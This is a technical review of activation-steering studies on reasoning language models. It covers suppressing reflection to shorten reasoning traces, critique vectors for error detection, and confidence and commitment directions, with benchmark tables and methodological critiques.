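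The first 150 MATH-500 problems were also used to build the direction, and α = 0.7 was chosen after the results were in. Both could have inflated the result, but neither seems to explain the saving, which was 23.4% on the other 350 problems, with no loss of accuracy, and 21.0% on 500 new problems with all settings fixed beforehand. Accuracy on the new problems fell by 0.6 points, but the data were consistent with a loss of up to 1.7 points, so the method missed its one-point target.

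The ablations use Qwen3-30B-A3B on GPQA-Diamond, where one question is worth half a point:

| Version | Change in thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | | 70.7% |
| Full method | −20.9% | 70.7% |
| Without PCA | −15.8% | 71.2% |
| Without removing the shared component | −43.4% | 67.2% |
| Steering all candidate layers | −22.1% | 66.7% |
| Adding a fixed vector instead of removing a projection | +27.8% | 69.2% |

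Keeping the shared component doubles the saving but leads to seven fewer correct answers, a large effect for a small change to the vector. The published overlap with the average activation is 0.0385 before removal. This appears to be a squared cosine, because random vectors score 0.00048, close to 1/2048, and this model's activations have 2,048 dimensions. If so, the shared component makes up about 4% of the vector's squared length, and removing it would turn the vector by only 11 degrees.

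A likely explanation is that the average activation, μ, is very long. Suppose each activation extends 100 units along μ, and reflection adds 5 units at right angles to it. The projection onto a vector with a cosine of 0.2 to μ would then include 20 units from the average and about 5 from reflection. Removing that projection mostly subtracts the same amount from every token's activation, whether or not the model is reflecting. That would shorten traces and damage other reasoning.

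### QwQ's low baseline

QwQ's 75.6% on MATH-500 is far below what others report for the unsteered model. Yan and colleagues measured 93.1%, and Chen and colleagues measured 91.1%. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports 95.4%, and *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports 97.2%. These scores are 15 to 22 points higher, a gap much too large for differences in sampling to explain.

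The problem is probably in the scoring. The average trace has 3,617 tokens, close to the 3,786 and 3,650 that Yan and Chen and their colleagues found, so the model seems to have reasoned normally. Its 65.2% on GPQA-Diamond is also close to the 63.1% in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. A program can easily extract a multiple-choice letter, but a mathematical expression can take many forms, so the scoring may have rejected correct answers that QwQ wrote in an unexpected format.

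If the scoring missed correct answers, the 26.4% saving is still usable, but the 0.8-point drop in accuracy is not. If QwQ really solves about 93% of the 500 problems, the scoring missed about 87 correct answers, and the score would not show any harm from steering on those problems. Steering could also change how QwQ formats its answers, which would change the score without any change in its reasoning. Yan and colleagues found a 0.3-point drop at λ = −0.96, which is better evidence that QwQ can reflect less with little loss of accuracy on MATH-500, though they used a different vector.

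### Where suppression failed

*Reflection Steering* compares its method with ReflCtrl and with CREST, a method from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*. CREST works on attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Zhang and colleagues train a classifier on each head to tell keyword-labelled reflective steps from others, and steer the 38% of heads where the classifiers do best. For each of these heads they compute v, the mean activation over reflective steps, filter it with PCA, and remove its component at the end of every step. With v at length one,

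r = x − (vᵀx)v

x′ = r × ‖x‖ / ‖r‖

The second line restores the activation's original length. The method has no strength setting, which Zhang and colleagues present as an advantage because it needs no tuning for each model.

The comparison uses default settings for both earlier methods:

| Model | Benchmark | ReflCtrl: tokens, accuracy | CREST: tokens, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH-500 | −13.9%, −1.0 points | +8.0%, −0.3 points |
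| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA-Diamond | −17.7%, −1.5 points | −3.4%, −3.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | +2.4%, no change | Not run |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | −2.3%, −1.5 points | Not run |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | −18.6%, −1.4 points | Not run |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA-Diamond | −7.0%, −2.1 points | Not run |

CREST was already weaker in Qwen3 in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. It shortened MATH-500 traces by 34% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In Qwen3-30B, it shortened traces by 8.6% on AIME problems and 6.0% on GPQA-Diamond, but did not shorten them on a coding benchmark. Zhang and colleagues give no MATH-500 result for Qwen3-30B, so the 8.0% increase does not contradict a published result. The GPQA-Diamond results do differ, since they saw no loss of accuracy.

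ReflCtrl increased Qwen3-8B's average output length by 2.4%, but this is only 104 tokens and may be noise. The unsteered 30B model's average length had a standard deviation of 67 tokens between runs. If the 8B model varies as much, the difference between two unsteered runs would have a standard deviation of about 95 tokens. It is safer to conclude that ReflCtrl had no clear effect than that it made the model reflect more.

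CREST's increase of 373 tokens is too large for that explanation, but it resembles the effect of steering with a random direction. Vitenko found that random directions lengthened Qwen3-30B-A3B's traces by 7.2% on similar problems. The additive version of *Reflection Steering* lengthened traces much more, by 27.8%.

### Direction, layer or defaults

ReflCtrl most likely failed in Qwen3-8B because its settings were untuned. Vitenko was able to shorten the same model's traces by adding a vector, the difference between the mean activations before ordinary paragraphs and those before "Wait". Vitenko added it at paragraph breaks and tuned its strength separately for each model. On 400 MATH problems with the same mix of difficulty as MATH-500, this saved 26.7% of tokens in Qwen3-8B and 25.9% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

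ReflCtrl's steering strength, λ, is also hard to transfer between models because Yan and colleagues multiply the raw difference of means by λ without rescaling it. In a model where reflective and ordinary activations lie close together, the same λ shifts the activations less. Testing several values of λ in Qwen3-8B would show whether the default was too weak.

The choice of layers may have contributed. ReflCtrl steers 24 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, while the calibration in *Reflection Steering* found only two that responded reliably. But in the 30B model, steering all the candidate layers hardly changed the saving and mainly hurt accuracy, so a poor choice of layers does not necessarily make traces longer. Researchers also cannot always choose a layer by copying its relative depth from another model. *SWEET* (2026) does this when it applies SEAL to Qwen3-4B, converting layer 20 of 28 to layer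 26 without tuning for accuracy. But in SEAL, Chen and colleagues steered at 71% of the depth in the small distills and 86% in QwQ-32B-Preview.

The direction and layers can't fully explain why the additive ablation failed, because projection removal succeeded with the same ones. Addition alone doesn't explain it either, since ReflCtrl also adds a vector and saved 17.7% in the same model on the same benchmark. The remaining possible causes are the size of the fixed shift, which the paper does not give, and where the method applies it. Projection removal acts on every generated token. If the additive version did too, it used the arrangement that Yan and colleagues found harmful in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

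CREST's direction is more plausibly at fault. Its vector is the mean over reflective steps, without the mean over ordinary steps subtracted, so it contains everything the two kinds of step have in common. In the toy model from the start, the backtracking mean (4, 5) and the ordinary mean (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.99. Removing the backtracking direction would erase almost all of the ordinary mean, and restoring the length would then magnify whatever was left. PCA does not fix this, because it keeps the shared part if that part lies among the main directions. CREST works in the distills despite this flaw, and nobody has tested a version on Qwen3 that subtracts the ordinary mean.

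Reflection may also be the wrong target for shortening reasoning traces. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) studied which experts Qwen3-30B-A3B uses for different kinds of sentence, then blocked the experts most associated with each kind. On 100 MATH-500 problems, blocking the reflection experts made traces 5% longer, while blocking the planning experts made them 22% shorter. In one example about choosing soldiers for a battalion, blocking the reflection experts reduced expressions of doubt from seven to three, but the number of sentences proposing a next step rose from 10 to 15, and the model still checked its answer four times.

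Wang and colleagues conclude that each round of checking begins with a plan, such as "Let me check again", so removing the doubt does not stop the check. The keyword methods would label that sentence as reflection. Suppressing a "reflection" direction may therefore save tokens because the direction includes the plan to check, and two directions with the same name could differ in how much of that plan they include. This is only indirect evidence about steering vectors, because Wang and colleagues changed the routing between experts. They also acknowledge that planning and reflection are often hard to tell apart.

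On 128 competition problems, even Vitenko's tuned difference-of-means vectors saved only 8.8% in Qwen3-8B and 5.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with estimated accuracy losses of 2.4 points (within the margin of error) and 3.9 points. SEAL's default vector saved 6.3% in Qwen3-8B on the same problems, with an estimated loss of 2.1 points. One possible reason is that more of the checks are necessary on hard problems, and a fixed direction suppresses both useful and useless ones.

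### Recipe transfer within one family

All these savings in Qwen3 and QwQ are examples of recipe transfer, since each model has its own vector. Vitenko separately tests mapping vectors between Qwen3 models. *Reflection Steering* also varies the recipe between models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it takes the two sets of activations from prompts that encourage reflection and prompts that tell the model to commit without revisiting its work. For Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, it takes them from steps sorted by text patterns, because those models respond less to such prompts. The 30B vector may therefore partly represent instruction-following, and the larger saving in the 30B model than in the 8B model could come from the different labeling method as well as from the model.

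The profiles do not match closely either. The number of usable layers ranges from 2 to 14, and the reduction in length on MATH-500 ranges from 6.6% to 26.4%. *Reflection Steering* also tests only suppression and mainly measures length, so its results do not show whether backtracking and self-verification fall by similar amounts.

The three models are also closely related, since QwQ-32B's traces helped train the teachers of both Qwen3 models. Only QwQ went through its own reinforcement learning, and its hybrid with its base model behaved more like the distills' hybrids than like those of the purely RL-trained models. The only result here from another developer's reasoning model is for gpt-oss-20b. Zhang and colleagues used CREST to shorten its traces on the 2025 AIME from 22,930 tokens to 17,665, but on the 2022–2024 problems the reduction was only about 8%.

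## Directions for detecting one's own errors

Making a model check its work more often does not necessarily make it catch more mistakes. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that, on average across eight models, over 90% of reflections only confirmed the earlier answer. This helps explain why suppressing reflection reduces accuracy so little on easier problems. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers when it reviewed them, and it changed three right answers to wrong ones.

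The number of mistakes a model catches depends on two things:

mistakes caught = mistakes checked × chance that a check finds the mistake

If a model makes ten mistakes, checks four of them and recognizes half of those, it catches two. It would catch four if it checked twice as many mistakes or recognized every one it checked. But a model that checks more often also rechecks correct steps, which uses tokens and can introduce new mistakes. A backtracking direction most obviously changes how often a model checks, whereas a direction for error detection should make each check more accurate.

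### Planting a mistake

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction of the second kind. Reasoning models seldom correct a wrong conclusion on their own, so they planted mistakes. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a reasoning trace and stopped just after an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6. Each model then continued the trace as if it had written the opening itself. A small verifier model checked both the trace's conclusion and the final answer against the correct answer.

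In one problem about selling duck eggs, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B carried the planted mistake through its trace and concluded that the answer was $20. After the trace ended, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct answer, $18. Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction because the trace never mentions a mistake. These are its rates on GSM8K, along with three variations:

| Model | Original problems | New problems | Question hidden | Trace ended right after the mistake |
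|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 69% | 41% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 77% | 71% | 62% | 78% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74% | 72% | 67% | 80% |

Qwen3-4B's rate on the original problems is low partly because, in another 43% of cases, the model openly corrected the mistake within the trace. The DeepSeek distills did so in fewer than 6% of cases.

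The new problems rule out memorised answers as the main explanation. It is harder to rule out that the model solves the problem again while writing its answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, but the trace still contains "3 + 4", so the model can redo the sum without detecting the error. The high rates when the trace ends early also fit this explanation.

Planted mistakes are also much easier to fix than natural ones. When the four models reached a wrong conclusion on GSM8K without a planted mistake, their final answers corrected it only 5% to 11% of the time, by my calculation from the published rates. A model that gets a problem wrong by itself has usually misunderstood something, and redoing the arithmetic won't help.

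### The critique vector

To extract a direction, Phan and colleagues paired two runs on each of 1,000 GSM8K training questions. One run had a correct trace and the other had a trace with a planted mistake and a wrong conclusion, but both gave the correct final answer. They averaged the activations over the final answer's tokens, then subtracted the mean for the correct traces from the mean for the traces with mistakes. During generation, they multiplied this vector by a strength α between −1 and 1 and added it at a single layer.

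The researchers extracted a new vector in each model and never applied one model's vector to another, so the result shows only that the extraction method transfers. They also chose the layer separately for each model, taking the one with the largest difference in accuracy between α = 1 and α = −1 on training problems. All four models are distilled (three are DeepSeek distills and the fourth is Qwen3-4B), so the experiments don't show whether the method works on models that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning.

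Both answers in each pair are correct, so the vector can't represent whether the final answer is correct. But only one of the two contradicts the trace before it, and the average includes tokens written after the correction. The vector may therefore partly represent disagreement between the answer and the trace, rather than detection of a mistake.

Phan and colleagues checked whether the difference came only from the corrupted traces. A linear classifier trained on the two kinds of run labelled about 99% of new recovered runs as recovered, but also 64% to 68% of runs in which the model never recovered. A second classifier, trained only on runs with planted mistakes, separated recovered from unrecovered runs with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. The activations therefore carry information about recovery, but the first result suggests that much of the vector represents whether the trace was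 corrupted.

### Gains in finding mistakes

In the main test, the models received worked solutions and had to give the position of the first mistake, or −1 if there was none. ProcessBench contains mathematics solutions, and BIG-Bench Mistake covers a wider range of logical tasks. The changes below are in percentage points of overall accuracy.

| Model | Layer | ProcessBench, unsteered | α = −1 | α = 1 | BIG-Bench Mistake, unsteered | α = −1 | α = 1 |
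|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 78.7% | −4.2 | +2.5 | 54.3% | −3.8 | +3.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13 | 40.5% | −1.5 | +2.5 | 25.6% | −5.1 | +7.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28 | 72.1% | −1.6 | +1.8 | 53.4% | −1.7 | +1.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 44 | 75.7% | −2.7 | +2.2 | 54.9% | −2.8 | +2.3 |

All 16 changes have the expected sign. As a comparison, the researchers steered with the input embedding of the word "wrong", and this had no consistent effect. They did not report controls using random vectors or a backtracking vector.

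The gains were smallest in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on both benchmarks, though this may depend on the problems used for extraction. When Phan and colleagues computed the vectors from MATH problems instead of GSM8K, the 14B model had the largest gain of the four at α = 1, 4.9 points on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. (They don't rescale the vectors, so the MATH vector may simply be longer.)

Such gains could also come from the model reporting mistakes more readily, without checking more accurately. It would then find more real mistakes but also raise more false alarms. Suppose it finds 60% of mistakes and accepts 90% of correct solutions. If steering changes these rates to 66% and 85%, accuracy on an even mix of correct and incorrect solutions rises from 75% to 75.5%, though the model may only be reporting mistakes more often. Something like this seems to happen in Qwen3-4B, where steering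 sometimes lowered accuracy on correct solutions. However, the model gets credit for finding a mistake only if it identifies the step where the mistake occurs, so flagging solutions at random would not help.

### More checks or better checks

Phan and colleagues also combined the critique vector with test-time scaling, which spends more computation on each answer. Whenever the model was about to end its trace, they added "Wait" and made it continue. This forces the model to do more checking, and the vector is meant to make that checking better.

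Adding "Wait" helped all four models recover from planted mistakes, and adding the vector helped further at every number of "Waits". On GSM8K with planted mistakes, Qwen3-4B went from 77% unsteered to nearly 90% with the vector added, and to just above 50% with it subtracted. The paper describes similar trends for the other models but shows them only as curves. The closest printed figures come from choosing the layer on GSM8K training problems, apparently with planted mistakes and without forced "Waits":

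| Model | α = −1 | Unsteered | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25.0% | 42.4% | 63.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.4% | 57.0% | 73.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.7% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.7% | 79.4% | 86.3% |

These figures flatter the vector somewhat, because the researchers chose each layer for its effect on the same problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B again gained the least.

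The vector adds a benefit even when the number of forced "Waits" is fixed, which is the best evidence that it does more than prolong reasoning. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the steered model may check its work more often between the forced "Waits", and the paper gives no counts of checks or tokens.

The gains mostly disappear when the models have only their own mistakes to find. Across four ordinary benchmarks and four models, adding the vector raised accuracy in seven of 16 cases, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in seven. On the two AIME sets, the largest gain was two problems out of 30. The largest gain on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 62.9% in Qwen3-4B, is hard to trust because the same model scored 96% on it elsewhere in the paper.

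Other attempts to steer toward correct reasoning have done no better. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, could predict from activations whether a trace would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.95 in Qwen2.5-3B. But removing the error direction raised accuracy by at most three points in that model and four in Qwen2.5-7B. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a three-million-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with explicit backtracking. They could also predict success, but in their first tests even the best steering settings corrected only five answers out of 256 and made three or four others wrong. Neither group steered a large reasoning model, so these results don't contradict the critique vector, but they do show that a signal can predict a mistake without helping the model avoid it.

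### A small model whose checks are visible

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, looked for the parts of a model that check its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The trained model writes each attempt in the same format and then marks it as right or wrong. With a target of 28, for example, it writes "(not 28)" after a failed attempt and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20.

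After the first few layers, a linear classifier could predict the model's verdict on an attempt with over 90% accuracy from the activations just before the verdict. Adding the classifier's direction to the activations could also change the verdict, but it made the model's check less accurate. In one example, the target was 46, and the steered model reached 52 and declared success.

Lee and colleagues then traced the verdict to two groups of components. In the later layers, some output vectors of the feed-forward networks promote words like "success" or "failed". Switching off the success vectors made the model less certain, but it usually still accepted correct solutions. In the earlier layers, 33 of the model's 576 attention heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target number when the model had found a solution. Switching off all 33, or just three of them, all in layer 17, almost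 always stopped the model from recognising correct solutions. It marked them as wrong and kept searching.

The three heads are not a complete mechanism, because other ways of ranking the heads gave different sets that also worked. The check is also unusually simple, because the model only has to compare its result with a number in the prompt, and most mathematics problems provide no such number.

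The researchers tested two other models by showing them five worked examples in the same format:

| Model | Heads switched off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Countdown model | 3 of 576 | Almost never recognised a correct solution |
| Base Qwen2.5-3B | The larger set of target-reading heads | Nearly always rejected the solution at first |
| Base Qwen2.5-3B | The same 3 heads | Weaker effect |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 351 of 1,920 | Usually rejected the solution at first, then corrected itself |

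The base model already had similar components, and reinforcement learning seems to have concentrated the check in fewer heads. The 14B model corrected itself with lines such as "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues think this hints at a larger verification circuit. A simpler explanation may be that the heads were working again by the time the model wrote "Wait", so the second check could have succeeded normally. They describe switching the heads off only when the model is about to give a verdict in brackets. In either case, the model could still backtrack after its first check had failed.

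### Before the words of correction

Signals linked to self-correction also appear before the correction in an ordinary chat model. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has no special training for long reasoning, toward irrelevant topics. When asked about probability but steered toward body positions, the model began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses.

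McKenzie and colleagues found 26 sparse autoencoder features linked to this behaviour. In 146 episodes, these features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in responses without self-correction. Their activity began to fall as the correction approached, while the activity of features with labels related to backtracking rose and peaked shortly after the correction began. Setting the 26 features to zero cut the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features did not reduce it.

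This timing suggests that the signal for a problem is separate from the signal for changing course. But the model doesn't need to monitor its own activations to correct itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the same off-topic text as the start of its response, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did on the same prompts. About half of the 26 features showed no clear difference between off-topic and on-topic text or responded more to on-topic text, so the features are not simply error detectors.

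### Critique and backtracking

The critique vector and the backtracking vector could be the same direction, but no published study appears to have measured the cosine between them or tested each on the other's task. The indirect evidence is mixed. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the critique vector decodes to "Wait", "but" and "however", much as one would expect of a backtracking vector. In Qwen3-4B it decodes to "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually", which sound more like verdicts. The layers chosen for the critique vector are close to those Venhoff and colleagues chose for backtracking (13 versus 12 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 28 versus 29 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B), but vectors for other behaviours peaked at nearly the same layers.

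Cheng and colleagues ran the closest cross-steering test and found that their confidence and backtracking directions had similar effects on backtracking, even though the two directions were nearly orthogonal. A low cosine similarity between the critique and backtracking vectors would therefore not show that they have different effects.

A direct test would take little work in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where researchers have already extracted both vectors. One could add the backtracking vector while the model looks for mistakes in ProcessBench, and add the critique vector while it solves ordinary problems, counting real revisions and empty checks in both cases. The two directions have different functions if the backtracking vector leads the model to produce more "Waits" and false alarms without finding more mistakes, while the critique vector helps it find more mistakes with the same number of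 checks.

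## Confidence and commitment in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and a distilled model

All four models with a critique vector learned to reason by distillation. Cheng and colleagues ran a single protocol on three 32-billion-parameter models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Olmo 3 32B Think and Qwen3-32B. The last two also went through reinforcement learning. In each model, they looked for a direction that represents confidence. They then tested whether it controls if the model stops or goes over the problem again once it has an answer.

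### Proposing the same answer again

An answer proposal is a sentence that contains an answer and could plausibly end the model's reasoning. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" counts, but "Maybe the answer is X" does not. Cheng and colleagues sampled four traces per problem on up to 200 problems from each of three mathematical benchmarks (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA) and two multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). A judge model identified the proposals, and the researchers checked by hand that it had not missed the last proposal in a trace.

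| Model | Traces with only one distinct answer | Average proposals in those traces | Backtracking word after an earlier proposal | Backtracking word after the final proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 84.4% | 8.6 | 60.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 | 89.3% | 6.0 | 52.2% | 0.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 87.6% | 4.7 | 61.8% | 1.9% |

In a typical trace, the model reaches an answer, writes "Wait" or "But", reworks the problem and gets the same answer, and it does this several times. Cheng and colleagues call this backtracking, but by the definitions used so far most of it is self-verification. Their experiments mainly concern the decision to recheck a finished answer, and don't cover mistakes that a model fixes mid-calculation, before it has proposed an answer.

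### How the two directions are built

To measure confidence, Cheng and colleagues stop the model after a proposal and add the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They read off the probability p(k) that the model gives to each digit k and take the expected value:

stated confidence = Σ k · p(k), summed over the digits from 0 to 9

A model that puts 60% on 9 and 40% on 7 has a stated confidence of 8.2. Proposals above the median count as high confidence and the rest as low. The confidence direction is a difference of means between 100 proposals of each kind:

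v_conf = mean(high confidence) − mean(low confidence)

The commitment direction uses no question about confidence. It compares the last proposal in a trace, after which the model stopped, with the earlier ones, after which it continued:

v_commit = mean(final proposals) − mean(earlier proposals)

The v_conf activations come from the end of the added sentence, where the model is about to write a digit, while the v_commit activations come from the last token of the proposal.

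The commitment direction should affect backtracking, because its two sets of examples differ in whether the model backtracks. It is less obvious that the confidence direction should. Across all the traces, stated confidence correlates at only 0.15 with whether the model stops, although the highest possible correlation is 0.59 because final proposals are much rarer than earlier ones.

The confidence direction is also fairly stable. Within each model, the directions from the five benchmarks have pairwise cosines of at least 0.85. The proposals rank in nearly the same order when the prompt asks for confidence from 1 to 100, or as "low", "medium" or "high".

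### Steering at a single token

Cheng and colleagues first steered only the last token of a proposal and measured the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word. They rescaled the direction so that α = 1 adds a vector as long as the average activation at the steered layer, which is a strong push. They chose the layer on separate validation proposals, then tested on 500 proposals, about half of them final. The table gives the best direction of each kind in each model, with changes in probability in percentage points. The layers listed are those for backtracking, and they chose the benchmark and layer for stated confidence separately.

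| Model | Direction | Layer | Backtracking word, α = −1 | Backtracking word, α = 1 | Stated confidence, α = −1 | Stated confidence, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 23 | +36.1 | −22.4 | −3.50 | +1.22 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 43 | +25.8 | −29.8 | −0.47 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3 | Confidence | 47 | +42.3 | −22.2 | −3.28 | +1.00 |
| Qwen3 | Commitment | 51 | +39.9 | −24.2 | −0.63 | +0.60 |
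| R1-Distill-Qwen | Confidence | 46 | +40.3 | −34.1 | −5.20 | +0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Commitment | 46 | +43.2 | −38.2 | −0.29 | +0.27 |

Lowering confidence makes a backtracking word more likely in all three models, and raising it makes one less likely. The reductions look smaller than the increases partly because the probability is already low at the final proposals. At the earlier proposals alone, raising confidence cuts the probability by 37 percentage points in Olmo 3 and Qwen3 and by 52 in the distilled model. Overall, the confidence direction does about as well as the commitment direction in Olmo 3 and Qwen3, and slightly worse in the distilled model.

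Cheng and colleagues report no control with random vectors, but adding and subtracting v_conf had opposite effects, so the effects are unlikely to come merely from disturbing the model. Because confidence tends to rise toward the end of a trace, they also tested whether v_conf represents position instead. They recomputed the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions, which removed 83% of the difference in position. The new direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

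All three models have 64 layers, and the confidence direction works best at 36% of the depth in Olmo 3, 73% in Qwen3 and 72% in the distilled model. Directions from the other benchmarks peaked at similar layers, 23 to 25 in Olmo 3, 47 to 50 in Qwen3, and 45 or 46 in the distilled model. The best depth is similar in the two models with Qwen bases, even though only one of them had reinforcement learning, so it seems to depend more on the base model than on how the model learned to reason. Venhoff and colleagues' backtracking vectors loosely fit this pattern, since they also worked best deeper in the Qwen distills than in the Llama one.

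### Why the effect runs one way

The confidence direction changes both backtracking and stated confidence, but the commitment direction changes little except backtracking. At α = −1, the commitment direction lowers stated confidence by 0.3 to 0.6 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 3.3 to 5.2 for the confidence direction. The gap looks smaller at α = 1 because many proposals already start near the top of the scale. When initial confidence is low, the confidence direction again has a much larger effect on stated confidence.

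Cheng and colleagues also used the logit lens to decode both directions into tokens. In Olmo 3, the positive end of the confidence direction decodes to words like "flawless" and "perfectly", and the negative end to words like "questionable" and "uncertain". In the other two models, the direction decodes to similar words in a mixture of languages, including Chinese for "undoubtedly" in Qwen3 and for "not necessarily" in the distilled model.

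The commitment direction decodes to words that join sentences. Its negative end gives "But" and "However" in the distilled model, and both "However" and "Therefore" in Olmo 3. The top token at Olmo 3's positive end is the first piece of the tag that closes the reasoning trace. (Qwen3's list is mostly fragments of Russian words, along with the Chinese for "but".)

These readings suggest that the asymmetry arises because the two directions act at different stages. The commitment direction may act close to the choice of words, by promoting "But" or the closing tag, neither of which matters when the model is about to write a digit. The confidence direction may act on an earlier assessment that affects both the digit and what the model does after an answer. A third direction, which Cheng and colleagues built from proposals with a high or low probability of a backtracking word, fits this explanation.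 It changed that probability more than the other two did, but had little effect on stated confidence.

The near-zero cosine between the two main directions is weaker evidence that they represent different things, because one comes from the end of a question about confidence and the other from the end of an answer. A model could represent the same assessment differently at those two points. Extracting the confidence direction at the proposal token, with the same high and low labels, would make the comparison fairer.

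### From one word to a whole trace

The model may keep reasoning even when "Wait" becomes less likely. Cheng and colleagues took earlier proposals followed by a backtracking word, steered the last token with α = 1, and checked whether the model ended its reasoning within 128 tokens.

| Model | Probability of a backtracking word | Reasoning ended within 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 86% → 38% | 4% → 14% |
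| Qwen3 | 83% → 13% | 7% → 22% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 83% → 12% | 11% → 37% |

In most cases, the model kept reasoning without its usual opening word. By contrast, adding a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is X" after the proposal in Olmo 3 lowered the probability of a backtracking word by only three points, but raised the share of traces that ended soon afterwards by 16 points, compared with 10 or 11 for steering. Neutral sentences such as "So the answer is X" accounted for about six of those 16 points, so part of the effect comes from repeating the answer. The next-token probability is therefore a poor measure of whether the model commits to an answer.

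Longer interventions provide better evidence. Cheng and colleagues let the model continue from a proposal while steering every new token, and compared the remaining length with that of unsteered continuations. These are the average changes in tokens after earlier proposals:

| α | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | +3,472 | +2,183 | +7,740 |
| −0.1 | +1,018 | +602 | +1,877 |
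| 0.1 | −647 | −284 | −751 |
| 0.25 | −1,282 | −618 | −1,239 |
| 0.5 | −1,742 | −473 | −1,446 |
| 0.75 | −1,906 | +2,170 | −694 |

Steering works in both the positive and negative directions in every model, but the effect of a given strength varies. Olmo 3 gives shorter continuations up to α = 0.75, with an accuracy loss of only 0.6 points. At the same strength, Qwen3 writes more than it does without steering, and its accuracy falls by 13.6 points. The distilled model tolerates positive steering fairly well but loses seven points of accuracy at α = −0.25. A strength that shortens one model's output can therefore lengthen another's, even though strength is measured in the same relative unit for all three.

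Cheng and colleagues also counted proposals at the most useful steering strengths for each model. This count is a closer measure of checking than length is. Steering toward more confidence reduced the number of proposals by 6.2 in Olmo 3, 2.0 in Qwen3 and 4.4 in the distilled model. Steering toward less confidence increased it by 6.0, 4.9 and 3.3, respectively. Accuracy never changed by more than 1.2 points.

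In one example, Olmo 3 was looking for the smallest set that meets a certain condition and proposed 107, the right answer. Without steering, it reasoned that the answer might be smaller because this was an Olympiad problem, and continued. When steered toward more confidence, it wrote "So I'll go with 107" and stopped.

Confidence also makes a model more likely to stop at a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues looked at incorrect proposals on problems where the same model had reached the correct answer at another point. Unsteered continuations from these proposals ended correctly 16% or 17% of the time. Steering toward more confidence lowered the rate to 11% in Olmo 3, 15% in Qwen3 and 14% in the distilled model. Continuations from correct proposals ended correctly slightly more often, except in Qwen3, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

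In practice nobody knows in advance where the proposals will appear, so Cheng and colleagues also steered whole traces at α = 0.1, either from the start or after the first 5,000 tokens. The changes in accuracy are in percentage points, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | From the start: length | From the start: accuracy | After 5,000 tokens: length | After 5,000 tokens: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
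| Olmo 3 | −15.2% | −2.3 | −7.1% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3 | −8.4% | −0.4 | −3.0% | +0.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | −20.0% | −1.2 | −10.4% | −0.7 |

Only Olmo 3's loss of 2.3 points is clearly larger than sampling error. Its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8% on AIME 2026, where early confidence could lead the model to settle too soon on a bad approach. Waiting 5,000 tokens avoided most of the loss but also removed about half of the saving.

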